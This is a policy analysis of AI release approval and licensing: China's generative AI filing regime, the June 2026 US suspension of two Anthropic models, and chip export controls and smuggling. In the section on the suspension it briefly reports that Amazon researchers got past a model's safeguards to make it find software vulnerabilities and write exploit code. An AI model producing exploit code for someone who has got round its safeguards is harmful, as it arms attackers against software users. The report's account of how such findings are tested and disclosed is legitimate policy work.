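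The United States restricted several of its own most advanced models in the summer of 2026, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing scheme. This was close to the one-sided rule that critics fear. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a few weeks after the first restrictions, but they probably don't explain the release, because a company plans and trains such a model over many months. Chinese commentators also did not necessarily see the restrictions as American restraint. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the demand that Anthropic shut out foreign users to Cold War tactics. A licence that treats foreigners as the danger may therefore provoke China more than one that tests every model for the same risks.

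The best evidence that competition has affected regulation in China comes from 2023. A draft of the generative AI rules would have required a licence in advance in every case, and the final version dropped that requirement. Abiri attributes the change partly to the race with the United States, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial because Beijing deliberates in private. At the time, American developers needed no licence. If Beijing relaxed its rules for fear of an unregulated rival, licensing American developers would reduce that fear. But the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. On her account, stricter American rules would give China more reason to stay lenient.

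If the United States introduced a modest licence, China would most likely continue at about the same speed for the first year or so, because its companies already want more chips than they can get. This prediction becomes less reliable as China catches up. If China were only a month or two from taking the lead, Beijing might well decide to move some chips from serving customers to research.

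## What has China's own approval system done to its AI industry?

China dropped the advance licence from its generative AI rules before they took effect in August 2023, but in practice officials still decide when a chatbot can be released to the public. This makes China the closest large-scale example of release approval, and the system has run for more than three years in a very competitive industry.

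### Who must file, and whether filing means permission

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that these requirements generally apply to ordinary chatbots and image generators.

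Two scholars disagreed about whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, wrote that regulators treated filing more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. They may disagree because China has two procedures. An older algorithm registration is mostly a formality. Public generative AI also requires a much harder filing, in which the company gives officials test accounts before launch. The officials question the model and the company retrains it, which can take several rounds.

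No company formally fails, but a company can stay in this loop for a long time. The regulator publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to release them.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that runs the system (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that call a model already on the list. The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the pace has risen from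 about 37 services a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026.

These totals are a poor measure of how many models China has developed. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records and found that one entry can cover a whole family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share an entry. Dozens of cities also offer companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, so companies may have filed some entries mainly for the money. These subsidies also give developers a reason to report their models, which none of the American bills does.

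### What officials test

The tests follow the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of them.

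Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it must refuse, and the other contains questions it must not refuse. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, presumably so that a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

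The standard's 31 risks don't include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. The standard requires developers to look for hidden backdoors and security flaws in their own systems, but not to assess how dangerous the model's abilities are. The pass mark reflects this omission by allowing one bad answer in ten, which may be acceptable if the answer is offensive, but not if it is a working recipe for a pathogen.

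It's also uncertain how closely companies follow the standard. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview from a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that companies rushing out new models will follow all of it. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei were among the organisations that helped to draft the standard, which may have made it less burdensome.

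### What the system leaves alone

The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This differs from a licence to develop, because a Chinese developer can train a frontier model, use it to write code for its successor and sell it abroad without filing.

The penalties have the same limits. The measures set no fines and refer regulators to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a breach, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. Suspension is a heavy penalty for a company that wants customers, but it would have little effect on one that wanted the model only for its own research.

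Later versions also seem to go through little of the process. Qian found that few developers filed their updates, and the regulator's latest notice lists only one changed filing in two months, among more than a thousand services. Under the national standard, companies should repeat their safety assessment after an important update, but they do this in-house. Officials may still follow new versions informally, since Bit Wise's sources said the regulator stayed in contact with companies after launch.

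### How long companies wait

Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months. In February 2026 Beijing's city government said it had cut the average to two months, partly by giving companies one-to-one guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Amodei proposes a wait of about this length for American developers, but the Chinese wait delays only the launch.

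Apple had a much worse experience. *Apple prepares to debut first AI features in China in December* (Gurman, 2026) reports that the company once expected to launch its Apple Intelligence features in China in May 2025. The date slipped to the end of 2025 and then to spring 2026, while officials told Apple little about the approval process. Apple received preliminary approval in July 2026 and began a trial for developers on 4 November. Public access is due in December, about 19 months later than planned. Apple's concessions included a filter that lets the government approve updates to the models.

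Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* reports that, besides getting approval, Apple had to find a local partner because the Google and OpenAI models it uses elsewhere aren't available in China. But an analyst quoted in the article attributes the delay to compliance costs rather than slow research. Meanwhile, Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese phone makers were already selling AI features. The same rules can evidently delay a domestic company by a few months and a foreign one by more than a year.

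### Catching up under heavy rules

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, cites China's record to argue that regulating AI does not mean losing the competition. China had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. When China issued its generative AI rules in 2023, its best models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen.

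Sheehan doesn't think the rules caused the recovery, and it can be explained without them. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and its large technology companies have the engineers and equipment to build at scale. It could also learn from American models. Without the rules it might have caught up sooner. American companies have since regained some of their advantage, which Sheehan attributes to capital and computing power. The gap has both narrowed and widened while the Chinese system stayed strict, so other things probably mattered more than the approval process.

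The recovery does put a rough limit on how much the rules harmed Chinese developers, since the harm was too small to cancel out those other advantages. This is evidence against the claim that any approval system would cripple an industry, but it doesn't show what would happen under a system that regulated more of the work inside labs.

Release approval also did not calm the competition inside China. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Qian saw a surge in filings for services built on existing models about three months later, and another in filings for newly developed models after about six months. Given how long review takes, this timing fits companies rushing to use R1 or compete with it. These companies all needed approval in China, but the rule limited when they could launch rather than how fast they could work.

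### Did smaller firms leave, or launch abroad first?

Sheehan writes that the early testing requirements led some companies to give up generative AI and move into industrial applications. Selling to businesses can also mean less scrutiny than running a public chatbot, though Bit Wise cites accounts of officials sometimes scrutinizing business products too. 01.AI, a prominent start-up, moved from consumer products to business services in early 2025, but it built those services on DeepSeek's models. This suggests that it moved because it had found a cheaper way to make money, not because the regulator had driven it out.

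There is no sign that companies are leaving China's AI industry in large numbers. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 newly established generative AI companies. Most of them can't be training large models of their own, and the figure doesn't show how many companies closed. Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* reports that the sector raised about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 182% of the total for all of 2025. The number of deals was 78% of the 2025 total, so the average deal was more than twice as large as in 2025. Small companies may therefore be getting a smaller share of the money even as their numbers grow.

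China's approval system has left many competitors at the top of the industry. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original open-weight model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four American ones. The Chinese count is hard to reconcile with the prediction that requiring approval for releases leaves only a handful of protected incumbents. The comparison doesn't show that China has more frontier developers than the United States, because American companies tend to keep their largest models closed.

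There is little evidence that the approval system leads Chinese companies to launch abroad first. Bit Wise raised the possibility in 2024, since a company could earn money overseas while its Chinese filing was pending. Chinese developers now depend more on foreign customers, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* attributes this to the low earnings of text models and general assistants in China. Those low earnings would give companies a reason to look overseas even if they could launch in China immediately.

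### Unregistered services and forbidden chatbots

Many services operate without complying. Between April and early July 2026, the regulator acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents (Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*). The campaign targeted failure to file, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 products (MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*).

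The fourfold rise could mean more violations, more thorough enforcement or both. Officials don't say how many of the 14,000 had failed to file, and many were probably small agents built on another company's model. A second phase, focused on harmful content, dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps by September (Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026)).

Public services are fairly easy to police because they have to reach customers. Huawei's app store now checks whether an AI app has a filing, and approved apps must display their own filing number or that of the model they use. These checks would reveal nothing about a model that a company keeps internal.

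Users have found ways round access bans too. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) ran scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release through the chatbot and trained a classifier to recognise the changes, such as more frequent use of the word "delve". They then used the classifier on newer preprints. By August 2023 about 12.6% showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was higher in countries where OpenAI barred access than in those where it was legal. Use was highest in China, even though no major Chinese chatbot was open to the public yet.

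Scientists who must publish in English have unusually strong reasons to want such a tool, so Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language. They still found more use where access was barred. But the study mostly covers the months before China's rules took effect, and OpenAI had also imposed its own ban. The study shows that determined users could reach a forbidden service running abroad, which is far easier than secretly building one.

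### New rules, but few about frontier danger

Since 2025 China has extended its rules mainly to more kinds of product and more kinds of social harm. Sheehan lists mandatory labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses among the newer concerns. In July 2026 interim measures on AI that imitates human companionship took effect, and the regulator announced the first seven filings for generative AI that runs directly on phones. The same month, China's state planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

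That law could eventually cover dangerous capabilities. So far, none of these changes requires developers to get permission to train a frontier model or use one internally. Beijing already has the officials, the test accounts and the power to delay a launch, so it could add tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to the existing filing. Covering models used only internally would be a much bigger step, because the 2023 measures exclude them.

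### How much an American licence would differ

China's experience bears most directly on the MONITOR Act, which would also delay releases. Even for that act, the comparison depends largely on how often a developer has to wait for a review. Suppose a company releases six versions of a model over two years and each review takes three months. If only the first version needs a full review, as often seems to happen in China, the company waits three months in total. If every version needs one, the reviews add up to 18 months, although some could overlap and research could continue throughout.

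The SAFE AI Act draft would go further than China has, because it also covers in-house use. Chinese developers have never had to wait before using their own models, so their progress is no evidence that American developers could keep progressing under such a delay.

China's experience can't tell us whether licensing leads to covert development. A laboratory there may lawfully train and use a frontier model without telling the regulator, so it has no need to hide one from the filing system. Failing to find a secret Chinese project would therefore not show that companies obey strict licences.

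The Chinese case is more informative about the regulators. Sheehan says they understood algorithms only crudely in 2022, and that years of meeting with companies and reviewing test results made enforcement faster and more reasonable. American officials would start with some experience, because the government's testing centre, CAISI, already examines models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But China's regulators learned on models that were well behind the frontier and were tested mostly for forbidden speech. American officials would be learning on the world's most advanced models, so a slow first year would set developers back more.

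## What happened when the United States required licences for two AI models in June 2026?

For about two and a half weeks in June 2026, Anthropic needed an export licence for two models it had already released. An export licence is government permission to supply a controlled product or service to foreign buyers. Although this requirement was formally much narrower than release approval, it made both models unavailable to everyone, including Americans. Researchers could see for the first time how customers and rivals behave when an American frontier model suddenly needs permission.

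### From a voluntary scheme to an order in ten days

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. Under it, developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

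A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

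At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council cites reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

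Anthropic objected the same day, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

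On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sources disagree about how long the episode lasted mainly because they use different end dates. Rasser counts 18 days to the lifting of the controls, the Atlantic Council counts 19 to the return of access, and Bove rounds down to two weeks.

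In the letter ending the requirement, which 9to5Mac quotes, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but stops harmless coding requests more often than before.

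### OpenAI has to wait as well

Two White House offices meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices did so because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and had not expected to need their approval for each customer.

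The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, so the request delayed the release by about 12 days. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

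### Was this a licensing system?

The legal basis for the June letter was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It isn't clear that these rules cover a chatbot. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the licence requirement. The Atlantic Council adds that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and that the department usually explains its restrictions publicly.

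The administration denies that it licenses AI. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Another official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

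But that second account is also the best evidence for the critics. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily before the order came. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI received a request and complied. It may well have complied anyway, since it had been cooperating before the order, but it almost certainly knew by then that refusing could lead to an order.

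This is roughly why the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the scheme voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is not on the left, reached the same judgement in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. It complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release.

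"Release approval" describes the system better than "licensing", since neither intervention stopped a company from training a model. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits, according to Fortune (2026). The biggest developers therefore know more about the requirements than a newcomer could, an advantage that published rules wouldn't give them.

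### Where the customers went

The most detailed figures on switching come from a blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of competing models. The post measures traffic in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The table groups the post's weekly traffic shares.

| Week in June | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Z.ai's GLM models | Four other Chinese vendors |
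|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 13.9% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 launched, then suspended) | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

The blog concludes that GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But much of GLM's growth could have come from people switching from other Chinese models, which would fit the figures at least as well. GLM gained 6.7 points while the four other Chinese vendors (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent) lost 8.5 between them, so the combined Chinese share fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5%, so some customers may have moved to another American company.

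The blog's daily figures show an older GLM model, GLM-5.1, already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of all traffic. The weekly table starts GLM at zero, apparently because it counts only GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when compared with the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share was 19.1% that week and 1.5 points lower at the end of the month. Total traffic grew by a third over the same period, so Anthropic was handling about a fifth more tokens than before the launch. It would probably have gained more if Fable 5 had stayed online, but there is no comparison group to show how much. GLM-5.2 would have attracted users anyway, because it was new, free to download, and available through paid services at about a tenth of Fable 5's price.

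Tokens are also an imperfect measure of business. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. GLM-5.2 needs about 42,000 tokens for a task that takes GPT-5.5 about 16,000, so a customer who switches from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 appears to increase demand. Many large companies also buy directly from developers rather than through OpenRouter.

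Analysts expected a larger effect. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory, and Rasser argued that each unpredictable pause risks pushing customers towards Chinese models. They may be right over a longer period, since a company that loses a supplier overnight has good reason to find a second one. But Chinese models were already ahead on OpenRouter before the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that their share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026, so the suspension came near the end of a long trend.

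### Rivals and allies

Graylin and Rosenwasser call GLM-5.2 "the market's reply" to the order and say that its timing was no coincidence. They date the release to 13 June, one day after Lutnick's letter, while the blog dates it to 16 June. Training a frontier model takes longer than four days, so the order could have affected only the launch date and the advertising. It plainly affected the advertising. Z.ai said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls, though the blog describes Fugu as a small model that coordinates others.

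*Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on Monday 15 June. The company had just announced a better model, so it's impossible to say how much of the rise was due to the US licence requirement. None of this shows that a rival increased its research spending or cut its safety work, which is the evidence needed to support the claim that licensing causes races.

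Allied governments had a more direct grievance. Institutions in about 15 countries had received an earlier version of Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme, and the order showed that Washington could cut them off. The analyst Paul Triolo told Gordon that governments would reconsider which companies to work with on "sovereign AI", models that a country develops and controls itself. In South Korea, the founder of the start-up Upstage said the country should become as self-reliant as it could. But South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to build Korean models, and Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, which is also American. These reactions were statements and existing plans, with no new budget. If allies do build their own frontier models because of the order, the spending will take longer to appear and will be hard to separate from what they would have spent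 anyway.

These events are weak evidence about training licences. Anthropic could keep training Fable 5's successors throughout, and a suspension of under three weeks is too short for a foreign laboratory to finance and train a model in response. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models, so some customers may have been reacting to that dispute and the chance that it would resume. A stable licence with published conditions would alarm customers less, but it could hold back research for much longer.

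### Does unpredictable permission make companies secretive?

The June events are relevant to one version of the concealment claim, which concerns companies that already operate openly. If officials can withdraw a model at any time for unpredictable reasons, releasing it becomes less attractive, and a company might keep its best models for internal use. It might also tell officials less, because they could use anything it tells them as grounds for a shutdown.

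The first response, keeping the model internal, would be expensive because the company would give up all of the model's sales. Suppose a model has 180 days on the market before something better replaces it. Losing 19 of them would cut its selling time by about 11%, and losing 12, as OpenAI did, would cut it by about 7%. A company that thinks the chance of a June-style suspension is one in three should expect to lose less than 4%. These numbers are illustrative, and they understate the loss if the first weeks are the most valuable or if customers leave for good. An indefinite suspension would change the calculation completely. But the risk of a repeat of June is a weak reason to give up on release, and both companies kept releasing new flagship models that autumn. Anthropic later paused general releases, but the reason it gave was misuse.

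It would be much easier for companies to share less information, so that is the more plausible danger. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with the testing centre CAISI if what they share can trigger enforcement. So far, the visible change has been towards more sharing. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (ways of getting round those safeguards), advance copies of its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

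However, Anthropic made those promises just as it was getting its models back, and they don't show what a company might leave out. A good test would compare the number and severity of flaws companies reported to officials before and after June, but outsiders don't have those records. The incentives are not reassuring. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and this did not protect it. Staying silent would not have helped either, because the finding that led to the order came from Amazon. Outside researchers may have the most reason to hesitate next time, since they now know that reporting a flaw can take a product away from its users worldwide.

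The June order covered foreign employees, so a company could not have fully avoided it by keeping a model in-house. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born. Some of them are US citizens, whom the order didn't affect, but a company that relies on its own models for research would suffer if even a third of its engineers lost access.

The framework finished in August may also limit how companies use new models internally. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, says that company employees can make only limited use of a new model during its 30-day review. This would make it harder for a developer to exploit a finished model quietly while waiting for clearance. But the executive order ties the review to a planned release, and participation is still officially voluntary. A company that never intends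 to release a model has no obvious reason to submit it, and by not submitting it would avoid the limits on its staff. Clearer criteria would not remove that incentive unless the review also covered models that companies use only internally.

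## Have export licences for AI chips led to smuggling and substitutes?

The June order lasted less than three weeks, but American companies have needed export licences to sell advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers, prosecutors and rival chipmakers have had years to respond. Chips are therefore the best-documented test of what happens when a government requires permission for part of AI development.

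But export licences deny a rival something it wants to buy, whereas a licence to develop AI restrains a country's own companies. Export licences are easier to evade. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so a smuggler only has to hide until the chips cross the border. An American company that trained a model without a licence would remain within reach of American courts and have to hide for as long as it used the model. Export licences also give the rival more reason to react. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips needs a substitute, but it loses nothing when OpenAI has to apply for a licence. The experience with chip controls therefore probably overstates how much evasion and foreign reaction a domestic licence would cause. It may understate evasion in one respect, because anyone with access to a model's files can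 copy them, whereas chips are physical objects that come mostly from one company.

### From a near-ban to case-by-case review

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued export controls on advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. The bureau tightened these controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department began requiring a licence for them too in April 2025.

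The US government lifted that restriction in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell chips in China if it received 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts.

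The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. Now they decide case by case, if the exporter shows that:

- American customers won't have to wait longer for their own chips;
- total shipments to China stay at or below half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
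- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment;
- the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin series, remain off limits. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default. A licence that officials nearly always refuse works as a ban, so export controls on the most advanced chips are closer to a ban than to the approval systems in most AI bills.

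It's unclear how many H200s have reached China. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could follow. By November, The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reported that American conditions made shipments difficult and that Beijing was reluctant to buy.

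The latest change covers chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Under the old rules, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the controls applied to where a chip went, not who used it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. They also need a licence to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

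### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that became public. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model covers shell companies that buy small lots from resellers in third countries, and real cloud companies that buy large quantities and pass some of them on. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of shell companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values, then ran the model many times with random draws from those ranges.

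CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, produced a larger estimate in April 2026. It counted in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one H100, and concluded that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch reached this by two routes:

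1. Starting from the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that the public learns of about a quarter of all diversion. The median was 530,000.
2. Starting from the Chinese market, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import directly. The median was 700,000.

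The agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the two organisations' estimates aren't independent. On the export side, the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the known total. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could later locate only about 86,000. If the missing 50,000 turned out to be outside China, the known total would fall by about 40%.

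The estimate depends even more on the assumed detection rate. Epoch considered rates from 10% to 80% and based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at 10%.

Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but a gap this large would be unlikely if smuggling were trivial.

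C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found a much smaller amount. It searched public documents for restricted chips and found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, as reported in Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. C4ADS warned that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and smugglers label their shipments as something else. Its figure is therefore a minimum and doesn't conflict with the larger estimates.

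### What share of China's computing power is that?

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips accounted for about a third of China's total by the end of 2025.

Epoch says that the publicly known smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That puts the supply from those two sources at roughly 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then be about a fifth of China's total at the bottom of Epoch's range, which is still a substantial share, and nearly three-fifths at the top. Epoch compares its median estimate with the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

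A national total doesn't translate directly into frontier models. Training one takes thousands of chips in one place, and many dealers sell only a few hundred at a time. But some restricted chips seem to have reached a frontier developer. The House committee cites press reports that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. A senior American official confirmed this to Reuters and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of which chips it had used.

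These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November 2026 ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips, some 1.2 million H100-equivalents, made up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what is usable for frontier training. Chinese companies therefore obtained a large part of the computing power that escaped the controls legally, through a gap that officials left open for years. This renting isn't smuggling, but ignoring it would make the controls look more effective than they were.

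### Prosecutions and penalties

The court cases are fewer than the estimates suggest, but some are very large.

| Case | Value | What the authorities allege |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro co-founder and two others, US, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | Sales through an intermediary, with dummy servers to deceive inspectors |
| Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore, February 2025 | $390 million | A shell company posed as the final customer |
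| Earthmade Computer, US, October 2026 | Over $300 million | Shipments through Malaysia and Singapore with false customer documents |
| Thai front companies, US, March 2026 | $170 million | An attempted order for 750 servers |
| Operation Gatekeeper, US, December 2025 | At least $160 million | Exports, some only attempted, of chips relabelled under an invented brand |

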